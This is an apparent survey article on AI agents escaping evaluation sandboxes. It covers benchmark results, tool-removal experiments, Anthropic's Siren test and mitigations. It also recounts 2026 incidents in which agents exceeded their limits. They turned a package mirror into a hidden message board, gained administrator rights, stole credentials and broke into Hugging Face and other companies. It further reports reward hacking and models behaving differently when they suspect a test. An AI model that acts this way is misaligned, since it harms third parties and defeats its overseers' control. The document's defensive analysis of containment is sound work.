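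Factors other than skill also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below the older GPT-5, and gave up before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, often after asking for proof of authorisation. Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed runs. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

### Why the benchmark can't rank utilities

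The 18 tasks varied the weaknesses but gave GPT-5 the same utilities, which is the right design for comparing weaknesses. GPT-5 escaped every time at the two easiest levels and never at the two hardest, and this difference must come from the weaknesses. A tester can conclude that keeping the control socket out of the container is more urgent than fixing the rarest kernel flaws, though both are necessary.

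The same design does not show which utilities the agents needed. The scores would be the same whether every success at level 3 depended on a compiler or the agents could have managed with a shell alone.

The published transcripts include one relevant case, in which Opus 4.5 tried a diagnostic command that wasn't installed and still escaped the container. A missing tool therefore doesn't always stop an agent, but one run with one missing command can't show how often it does.

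The benchmark's development offers better evidence about configuration. Models found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended, two of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues turned off password logins, replaced the default keys, and removed kernel features that the tasks didn't need. These fixes work whichever login program the agent uses, including one it wrote itself.

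Every SandboxEscapeBench task uses a flawed container, but SandboxBench, a smaller benchmark from Inspect Evals, includes a challenge with a default Docker container and no planted weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had root and a set of preinstalled tools in that container and did not escape, although it passed five of the seven escape challenges that had a weakness. Well-chosen tools were not enough without a flaw to exploit. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones are much better at finding flaws that nobody planted.

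### Edera's test of its own product

Edera, which sells container isolation software, replaced the container boundary instead of removing tools. Like Kata Containers, its product gives each container its own lightweight virtual machine. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the product blocked 16 of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 scenarios, reduced the effect of one and left one open.

In the open scenario, the container had a host directory mounted in it, through which Edera could read and change the host's files. The company says this is by design, because its software isolates a workload but doesn't correct the operator's configuration. Its headline claim of zero escapes therefore applies only to customers who don't mount host directories.

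Edera was testing its own product, and it ran only 14 of the 18 scenarios on a live system. It assessed the other four by reasoning about the product's design. It also appears to have tried the known attacks itself instead of repeating the benchmark's runs with AI agents, so its claim that the escape rate of language models falls from about 50% to zero is a prediction.

Edera ran one trial with a model, giving Claude Opus 4.6 root in a container with every Linux capability, the product's design documents and several days to break out. The model failed. A single trial can't establish that the boundary would hold against a stronger model, but the result fits the earlier argument for virtual machines, since the agent failed despite having plenty of tools and privileges.

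Edera argues that the root cause of container escapes is the shared kernel, not misconfiguration. Its results only partly support this. A separate kernel made most of the misconfigurations harmless, but the one scenario left open was a misconfiguration that no kernel could correct.

### What happens when researchers remove tools

The closest thing to a removal experiment is in *Patch-to-PoC*, by Pu, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave an agent the patches for 100 real flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to write, for each one, a program that crashes an unpatched kernel in a test machine. This task differs from escaping a container, but it demands similar knowledge of the kernel.

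The researchers noticed that the agent often used utilities that configure particular parts of the kernel, such as its firewall. They removed these utilities from the test machine, told the agent not to use them and blocked any attempt to start them. They ran the experiment with two models and made the other changes in the table separately.

| Condition | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
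| All tools | 56% | 47% |
| Without the specialised utilities | 46% | 50% |
| Without the debugger | 55% | 47% |
| Without the written explanation of the patch | 39% | 36% |

Neither change from removing the utilities was statistically significant. When Pu and colleagues repeated the first test of the stronger model, with all its tools, the result was 52%, so a difference of a few points means little.

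The agents' methods changed much more than their success rates. The stronger model used command-line utilities in 31 of its 56 successful programs when all tools were available, but in only 2 of 46 after the removal. The agents read more of the kernel's source code and made the same requests to the kernel directly from programs they wrote. They could do this because they still had a compiler and the standard code libraries.

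These results are good evidence that an agent can replace a convenient utility, but they don't prove that removing it had no effect. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on the stronger model runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 4. The 100 cases are too few to rule out a loss of 10 points, which would matter to a tester.

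Removing information lowered the success rate more than removing tools did. Without the developers' written explanation of the patch, the rate fell by 17 points for the stronger model and 11 for the weaker one, even though the agents could still see the changed code.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies from several countries tested two unnamed models on hacking puzzles. They removed either the harness function that runs shell commands or the one that runs Python scripts. The shell and Python both remained installed in the container.

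Success fell somewhat, and removing the shell function affected one model more than the other. The agents usually found a simple workaround, starting Python from the shell or the shell from Python, but this took much more effort. On one set of puzzles, removing the Python function increased token use 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Part of this increase may be artificial, because the instructions still mentioned the missing function and the agents sometimes tried to call it.

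Taking a function out of the harness doesn't take the program away from the agent, so testers shouldn't count it as removing the tool. A missing tool may also make an agent work harder even if the agent still succeeds. That extra effort could cause a failure on a tight budget but go unnoticed on a generous one. Seah and colleagues suggest removing the Python installation itself in a future test.

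Stronger models seem to depend less on the tools they are given. *Lita* (2025), a study of coding agents, compared an agent that had only a terminal with versions that had extra tools for editing files and planning. Strong models did about as well with the terminal alone, and sometimes better, while weaker ones still needed the extra tools. Even if removing a tool stops today's weaker models, it may therefore not stop later ones.

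SandboxBench suggests that missing files can stop a capable agent. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed one of its escape challenges because, according to Inspect Evals, the container lacked files they needed to build a program. GPT-5 probably had the necessary skill, since it solved a task with the same kind of weakness in all five of its SandboxEscapeBench runs, though the two containers may have differed in other ways.

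The missing files had to match the host's kernel, which made them much harder to replace than a file viewer. But the challenge was possible only because the container had a Linux capability it didn't need. Removing that capability would protect the host even if the agent found the files or brought them in.

### An experiment that would rank utilities

To find out which utilities matter for escape, researchers would need to keep the weaknesses the same and vary the tools. They could do this with SandboxEscapeBench's public tasks, inside the same protective virtual machines:

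1. Build one image with all the standard utilities and several others that each lack one class, such as compilers, package managers or network clients. The shell has to stay, because the harness sends its commands through it.
2. Block the internet in every version, while keeping any internal connections the task needs. Otherwise, the agent could download what the researchers removed.
3. Check whether each task is still solvable without the missing class. If the original solution no longer works, an expert should look for another. A tool that a task can't be solved without is a different finding from one that merely makes it easier.
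4. Run the same models with the same token budget on every image, and compare both how often they escape and how many tokens they use.

The fourth step should include weak and strong models, given the results of *Lita*. Researchers should also record crashes and refusals separately, so that they don't mistake either for the effect of a missing tool.

Removing one class at a time could still give a misleading answer. Suppose an agent can do a job with either a compiler or a Python interpreter. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant, but removing both might stop the agent. The experiment therefore needs some images that lack two classes, or a second series that starts from a bare image and adds one class at a time.

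The test has to be different for programs that grant extra privileges, because the agent is already root in most SandboxEscapeBench tasks. Researchers would have to start the agent in an ordinary account and use tasks where reaching the host requires root.

There is also a problem with interpreting the results. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of agents that query databases, points out that a tool often does two things for an agent: it performs an action and it shows the agent part of its environment. Removing the tool takes away both. The study separates them by giving the agent the information after taking the tool away. If *SR* is the success rate, *A* the full set of tools, *B* the set without the tool but with its information supplied, and *C* the set with neither, then:

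*SR*(*A*) − *SR*(*C*) = [*SR*(*A*) − *SR*(*B*)] + [*SR*(*B*) − *SR*(*C*)]

The first bracket is the loss from being unable to act through the tool, and the second is the loss of information. In a container, the tool might be a diagnostic command that lists the agent's privileges. If nearly all the loss came from the missing information, deleting the command would add little protection, because an agent can often learn the same facts elsewhere.

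This split could differ between models. When Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had, Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5 gained little except at small token budgets. Missing diagnostic tools might therefore hinder Opus 4.5 more than GPT-5, although nobody has tested this.

Researchers need roughly *n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² runs per image to detect a fall of *d* in a success rate near *p*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would take about 390 runs per image, or 22 for each of the 18 tasks. Five runs per task would be too few, because they could reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more.

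Running each task 22 times on eight images would take 3,168 runs per model and cost only a little over $3,000, at the first round's price of about a dollar a run. Runs with the larger token budget would cost more. Inspect Evals already lets testers supply their own images for SandboxBench, so they could try a small version on the containers they use. Most of the work would be building the reduced images and checking that each task is still solvable.

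## What the publicly reported incidents depended on

Since 2024, AI companies and a government tester have reported several evaluations in which agents acted on systems outside the test. These involved strong models in working test environments, and the fuller accounts describe what the agent had available and which control failed. But nobody designed the incidents as experiments, so they can't isolate the effect of one missing program, which Pu and colleagues tried to do. None of the testers appears to have repeated a run with a smaller image, so whether removing a utility would have changed the outcome is a matter of judgement.

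### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

OpenAI described an early case in the September 2024 system card, or safety report, for its o1 models. A model had to break into a target container and read a secret, but the container had failed to start. While looking for the cause, the model found that the virtual machine running the exercise accepted commands for its Docker service over the network. It used the service to start a new copy of the target and read the secret, without finding the flaw the exercise was about.

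The model could control the other containers because access to the Docker service was not adequately restricted. Leaving Docker's command-line client out of the image would probably not have helped, because any program that can send network requests can send the service the same commands. Blocking access to the service from the agent's network would have prevented the shortcut, whatever programs the agent had.

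### OpenAI's package mirror

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's later technical report on the incident is the most detailed public account of an agent getting out of a test environment. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full abilities.

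Each run had its own container, with tools that included a shell, Python, a browser and package installation. OpenAI wanted agents to have a usable computer, so it kept these tools and relied on separate network controls to contain the agents. Runs for some tasks were supposed to have no internet access, while runs for others could read websites through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

Packages came from an internal mirror running JFrog's Artifactory package server, which could fetch files from the internet. An agent without an internet connection could therefore still reach a server that had one. Many workloads logged in to the mirror with the same credential. OpenAI called it a reader credential in its timeline, but agents used it to leave messages on the mirror.

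### Early signs

The first known file from an agent appeared on the mirror on April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, until the mirror served as a message board. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting a software flaw.

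By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach outside websites through the mirror. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

Agents in an unrelated workload misused the web cache that day. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the later intrusion. This misuse shows that a service meant for reading the web can also carry requests that change something on another company's site, unless the operator blocks them.

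On June 26, agents used the shared credential and another flaw to gain administrator rights over the mirror, and they later ran their own scripts on it. A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network on June 27. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the mirror as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

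The agents' heavy use of the mirror made it crash late on July 4. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts, took the mirror offline and built a new one. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of requests agents could send. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8 through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. The new restrictions had lasted less than two days, and OpenAI had paused its cyber evaluations for part of that time. Fixing known flaws wasn't enough to secure the mirror against agents that could find new ones.

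### Intrusion, detection and disclosure

The agents soon made a new message board out of the mirror's folder names. On July 9, one agent gained root access in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. Both had escaped the sandbox but were still inside the virtual machine. OpenAI doesn't describe any agent breaking out of a virtual machine into the computer running it. When the second agent tried to reach the internet from the virtual machine, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the mirror instead.

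The agents suspected that Hugging Face held answers to their test. On July 10, one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They went from access to a single worker to administrator rights on several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

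An internal research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and work with other agents, and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, was also involved.

The damage from each stolen credential depended on the rights attached to it. Some of the temporary credentials came from a cloud provider's metadata service, a source that CISA and its partners had warned about in 2024. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a credential that let it read information about a single machine and the container group it was using, but the cluster denied its request for stored secrets. Another agent found a credential with much wider rights and used it to inventory a whole cluster.

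Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research environment. On July 20, investigators connected this activity with the break-in and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21. The alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and nearly eight weeks after the internal team had noticed agents using the internet.

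### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

A separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure triggered the July 19 alert at 12:03 UTC and continued while staff investigated. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring. At 15:59, they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from a container running the mirror to its host machine. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

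The kernel flaw matters for choosing a boundary because it let agents escape from a container that ran a supporting service rather than the test. If a tester puts the agent in a microVM but runs the package mirror in an ordinary container on an unpatched machine, the agent can still reach a container that is easier to escape than the microVM.

In another run on July 19, agents powered by a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror's storage, and used them to become administrators again.

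An agent also replaced a trusted container image in the mirror's storage with one it controlled, so that its target might start from that image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the substitute. Pinning images by digest, as UK AISI does, should protect against this, provided the tester gets the digest from somewhere other than the compromised mirror.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM and, at first, denied all outgoing connections. It blocked access to the mirror and later removed it from the environment.

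Each change dealt with a different problem. A microVM alone wouldn't have closed the route through the mirror, which agents could reach over the network from inside their containers. The agent with root access in the virtual machine still needed the mirror to reach the internet. Removing the mirror closed that route, and denying outgoing connections blocked other routes that OpenAI might not have found.

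OpenAI then described longer-term changes:

- **Network access.** High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, except for a cached web service that specific tasks need. One set of network controls works at the sandbox and an independent set at the cluster.
- **Control of the boundary.** Agents and compromised services should not be able to change their own network limits. On July 19, agents had used stolen cloud credentials to create connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal environment to the internet.
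- **Supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.
- **Monitoring.** New sensors on host machines look for signs such as privilege escalation, and OpenAI is adding decoys that reveal an intruder. Other models check the agents' written reasoning and actions.
- **Stopping a run.** If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a tool that can halt all evaluations of a given type.

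OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The company improved this monitoring after it knew what had happened, so it may not work as well against an unfamiliar attack. Earlier detection also wouldn't have been enough without a different response, because staff already knew on June 27 that agents were using the mirror to reach other systems and let the run continue.

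### Whether a smaller image would have stopped the agents

Even without the package installer, the agents could still have sent requests to the mirror from Python or the shell. Their messages and attacks weren't normal package installations anyway.

Removing every interpreter would have ruined the test, because ExploitGym requires models to write working exploits. OpenAI could more easily have installed the necessary packages in the image beforehand and given the containers no route to the mirror. Some tasks might have become harder to set up, but the agents would have kept nearly all their tools.

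OpenAI could also have removed the shared credential without affecting the agents' ability to write code. The credential made the first message board possible and gave agents a starting point for becoming administrators. Removing it later did not solve the problem, because agents had already learned a great deal about the mirror and parts of the rebuilt version accepted requests without a login.

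In one training run, a preinstalled utility gave the agent rights it otherwise lacked. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges and used them to change the time shown on a post, which the website's interface didn't allow.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. These runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations.

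Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities. In these exercises, a player attacks a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet reachable.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise and affected the same company, so it is also reasonable to count them as one incident, which gives three incidents in total, or about one per 47,000 runs. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will misuse an open connection, because Anthropic selected runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and some of those may have had no working route.

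Claude reached the internet differently in each incident, as the July account and a longer analysis that Anthropic published in September explain:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a direct connection from its container. The fictional company it had to attack shared a name with a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data.
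- **Claude Mythos 5** found credentials in the exercise that gave it access to the internet. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of these leaked a security company's credentials, which Claude used to enter the company's database.
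- **An internal research model** reached the internet through its practice targets, which had connections of their own. When its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model searched for alternatives and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after failing to abort its task. The first search had missed the set of transcripts containing this run. It is the seventh known run, but it doesn't belong in the calculation above because it wasn't among the 141,006. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

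A missing utility would have been a small obstacle in most of these runs. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques against weak passwords and services that required no login, and these are easy to script.

Registration checks were a harder obstacle in Mythos 5's run, and they slowed Claude down considerably without stopping it. Claude chose its plan within the first 70 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. It spent most of the intervening time trying to register with PyPI, which required an email address, and looking for a phone number so that it could get one. Claude could write a missing upload program itself, but it had no way to create a working phone number. It eventually found a free email provider that didn't ask for one.

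Anthropic has since criticised the models' judgement as well as the test set-up, but it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Testers therefore have to check more than the agent's own container. A connection test run there would have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 exercise, but it could have missed the other two routes described above, which depended on credentials in the exercise and on the practice machines.

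### Meta, Google and the shared test environment

On August 5, 2026, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during a cyber test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case, and contrasts it with the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) names the model and quotes Irregular's statement that there had been no "sandbox escape". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

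Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers in May, during another test by Irregular, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). The models reportedly retrieved no information. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed lapse of this kind (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

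Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular attributes the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue and says it informed the companies in late July. The OpenAI breach is presumably separate from the Hugging Face incident, which started in OpenAI's own environment. At a conference on November 3, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) adds that Irregular fixed the error the day it found out.

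If Irregular is right, these cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. They show that models from several companies will attack real systems when this particular set-up fails, but not that containers have several different weaknesses. There may also be more cases. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined in August to say whether the problem had affected other clients.

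According to Irregular, the incidents in Meta's and Google's tests depended on the open connection, so removing a network client would probably have changed little there too.

### Internet access given on purpose

In the UK AISI incident, agents acted against real people in a few runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this incident from the misconfigured tests because UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. UK AISI says it wanted agents to have the same tools as an attacker.

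The incident did not require any isolation layer to fail. The test lacked the tighter internet limits and real-time monitoring that UK AISI later added. Deleting a browser or download program would have made the test less realistic and left the internet connection open.

### The incidents compared

The last column of the table assumes that the agent keeps a shell or an interpreter, as it would in most evaluations.

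| Incident | Failed control | Class of tool involved | Likely effect of removing the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | The agent's network could reach the Docker service | Container-service access | Little; the agent could contact the service with another program |
| OpenAI's message board, from May 2026 | Agents shared a credential and could leave messages on the mirror | Package tools and network clients | Little; removing the credential earlier would have helped more |
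| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | The mirror had an outside connection and unknown flaws | Package mirror and network clients | Little from removing the installer; removing the mirror would have closed the main route |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 2026 | A machine running the mirror had a known kernel flaw, and stolen credentials had wide rights | Interpreters and cloud clients | Little; patching and narrower credentials would have helped more |
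| OpenAI's training run | The browser had root privileges | Browser | Would have closed this route, as would running the browser without root privileges |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The container had direct internet access | Network clients | Little |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise gave access to the internet | Network clients and package-publishing tools | Some delay at most |
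| Anthropic, internal research model | The practice machines had internet access | Network clients | Little |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | A misconfiguration left internet access open | Network clients | Probably little |
| Meta, reported in August 2026 | Irregular's test environment had internet access by mistake | Network clients | Probably little |
| Google, May 2026 | The same fault, according to Irregular | Network clients | Probably little |
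| UK AISI, reported in August 2026 | Agents had intentional internet access with too few limits and no real-time monitoring | Network clients | Little while the connection remained open |

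## Do agents take a way out when one exists?

SandboxEscapeBench instructs agents to escape, but in the incidents of 2026, agents acted on outside systems without being asked. How secure a container must be depends on how often agents do this. A tester can tolerate a few undiscovered flaws if agents nearly always leave openings alone, but any flaw may lead to an incident if they routinely use them.

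In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task. It observed that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. In November, the company published Siren, an evaluation of how often its models do this.

### How Siren works

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. The 26 sandboxes include Linux namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the tasks are ordinary software development and operations work. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service.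 The prompt may mention a deadline or the cost of failure, but it never gives the agent permission to leave the sandbox. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same test.

The weakened sandbox sits inside a second sandbox that has no connection to the outside world, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

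杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, lists three separate measures:

- Reaching outside: the agent accesses something beyond the sandbox, or tries to.
- Use: the agent makes use of what it found there.
- Misaligned use: the agent does so without authority, even on a generous reading of the task.

Suppose an agent has to restart a service but lacks the password, which is in a file on the host. Trying to open that file counts as reaching outside. Logging in with the password counts as use, and is misaligned if nothing in the task could reasonably permit it.

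### What the models did

Anthropic ran six models without the safeguards in its released products. The four recent models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Of the two older models, Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%.

Press accounts of these figures give quite different impressions. The headline of Cross (2026), *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, equates reaching outside with escape, although the measure includes failed attempts. Wired wrote that the recent models "fell for the honeypot" in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, which leaves out the cases where they looked outside and went no further. Even if the model with the highest misuse rate was also the one that reached outside least often, misuse followed in only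 about one in 13 of the cases where it reached outside.

Which figure matters to a tester depends on what is outside the container. An agent that looks around and stops does little harm if the host holds nothing sensitive. But if the host holds passwords or scoring tests, just reading them is a leak or spoils the result, so the higher figure is the relevant one.

The improvement also appears outside Siren's scenarios. In a separate escape evaluation that Faisal describes, with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time. The rate was just over 3% for both Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and about 5% for Sonnet 5.5.

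Anthropic hasn't fully established what caused it. O'Rahilly told Wired that the company had added training on this kind of behaviour, which could be a driving factor. He also suggested that smarter models may misbehave less often partly because they think about the temptation before acting.

### Rules, reporting tools and automatic review

The easiest mitigation is to add a paragraph to the prompt. The one the researchers used named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, one of which was to stop and say so if the task required something the model hadn't received. This made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. 杨 reports that the rate for the four recent models fell to about 2% or less.

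Other wording in the prompt also made a large difference. According to Faisal, removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points, but removing two other kinds of instruction lowered it by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. One kind gave the model wide powers over its machine, and the other asked for a thorough search and an account of everything checked. Testers often write such instructions to get a model's best effort, without thinking about the boundary.

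A description of the sandbox should also be accurate. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the prompt said there was no internet access, and Claude then attacked real systems. A rule naming the machines the agent may attack would have stayed correct even with the network open by mistake.

The second mitigation was a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. It gives an agent that finds a flaw an alternative to exploiting it or abandoning the task. Faisal reports that the tool reduced reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 points. In an evaluation, testers could also learn of a configuration mistake in time to fix it, provided that somebody reads the reports and acts on them.

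The third mitigation, which Anthropic calls auto mode, checks each action before it runs and blocks those that don't fit what the user wanted. Unlike the command rules discussed earlier, it checks a command's purpose as well as its wording. Anthropic tested it by replaying recorded cases of misaligned use. Cross reports that in 96% to 100% of these cases, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched the restricted material.

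That result probably overstates the protection in a live run. In a replay, the agent can't respond to a refusal by trying another route. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren both to tune and to test auto mode, so it may do less well on unfamiliar cases. A tester would want to know how many harmless commands auto mode blocks, since each wrongly blocked command could spoil a result.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

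With all three of Anthropic's mitigations in place, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these results come from a particular test and aren't rates for real use. It also cautions that the mitigations don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox properly.

### Whether the models knew it was a test

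A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI describes an agent that used its surroundings and its knowledge of the institute to work out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI considers this a threat to the validity of such experiments.

Evidence conflicts on whether agents behave better or worse when they suspect a test. O'Rahilly told Wired that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real, in which case Siren would overstate the problem. But according to *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post about a Japanese news article, Anthropic cautioned that newer models may hold back because they suspect a test. UK AISI and Anthropic have also disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the institute's own incident,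 according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic measures how often its models notice a test but not how much this changes what they do. In Anthropic's general behaviour audits, which are separate from Siren, recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1. The most careful of the Mythos models is thus also the one whose choices most often depended on noticing the test, and nobody has separated the two effects.

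Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This was a single transcript from an older model whose task was to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The uncertainty matters less to a tester than to a company releasing a product, because agents in an evaluation container are in fact being tested. Agents that suspect a test in Siren will probably suspect one in other evaluations too. The danger for the tester is that an agent recognises the test and wrongly concludes that everything it can reach is part of the test.

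### Tasks that no model could solve

OpenAI's investigation of the July incident points to a cause that Siren's scenarios only partly cover. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. In OpenAI's many attempts, no model ever solved 198 of them. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

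(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the message board, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use it. The practical concern is the same under either explanation, because an agent that is stuck and has plenty of budget left is the most likely to start probing its surroundings.

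Training had strengthened agents' habit of probing for flaws. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion.

OpenAI also found that models were especially prone to probing when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. Removing utilities from an image leaves an agent with fewer ready-made programs, but if it also makes a task unsolvable, it may give the agent a reason to look for a way out. This is a reason to check the tasks after removing utilities.

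Testers can reduce the problem by confirming that each task has a working solution in the exact image they use, as Marchand and colleagues did for SandboxEscapeBench. That isn't always possible, because testing the strongest models may require problems nobody has solved. In those cases, testers can let the agent declare a task impossible and can limit how long it continues without progress.

### Which safeguards a test has to remove

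After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of a released product instead of the light, generic prompts researchers normally use. OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the Codex harness in another. The Codex prompts, much like Anthropic's six rules, encourage the model to stay within bounds.

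The two companies' results support using low-effort behavioural measures, but evaluators often leave out safeguards on purpose when testing dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says it is standard practice to run cyber evaluations without the cyber safeguards of released models. The models in its incidents attacked real systems even though they still had their safety training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in the UK AISI test, where the institute had enabled internet access and the cyber safeguards were off. The rate in Anthropic's own review was about one run in 23,500, so a rate from one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.

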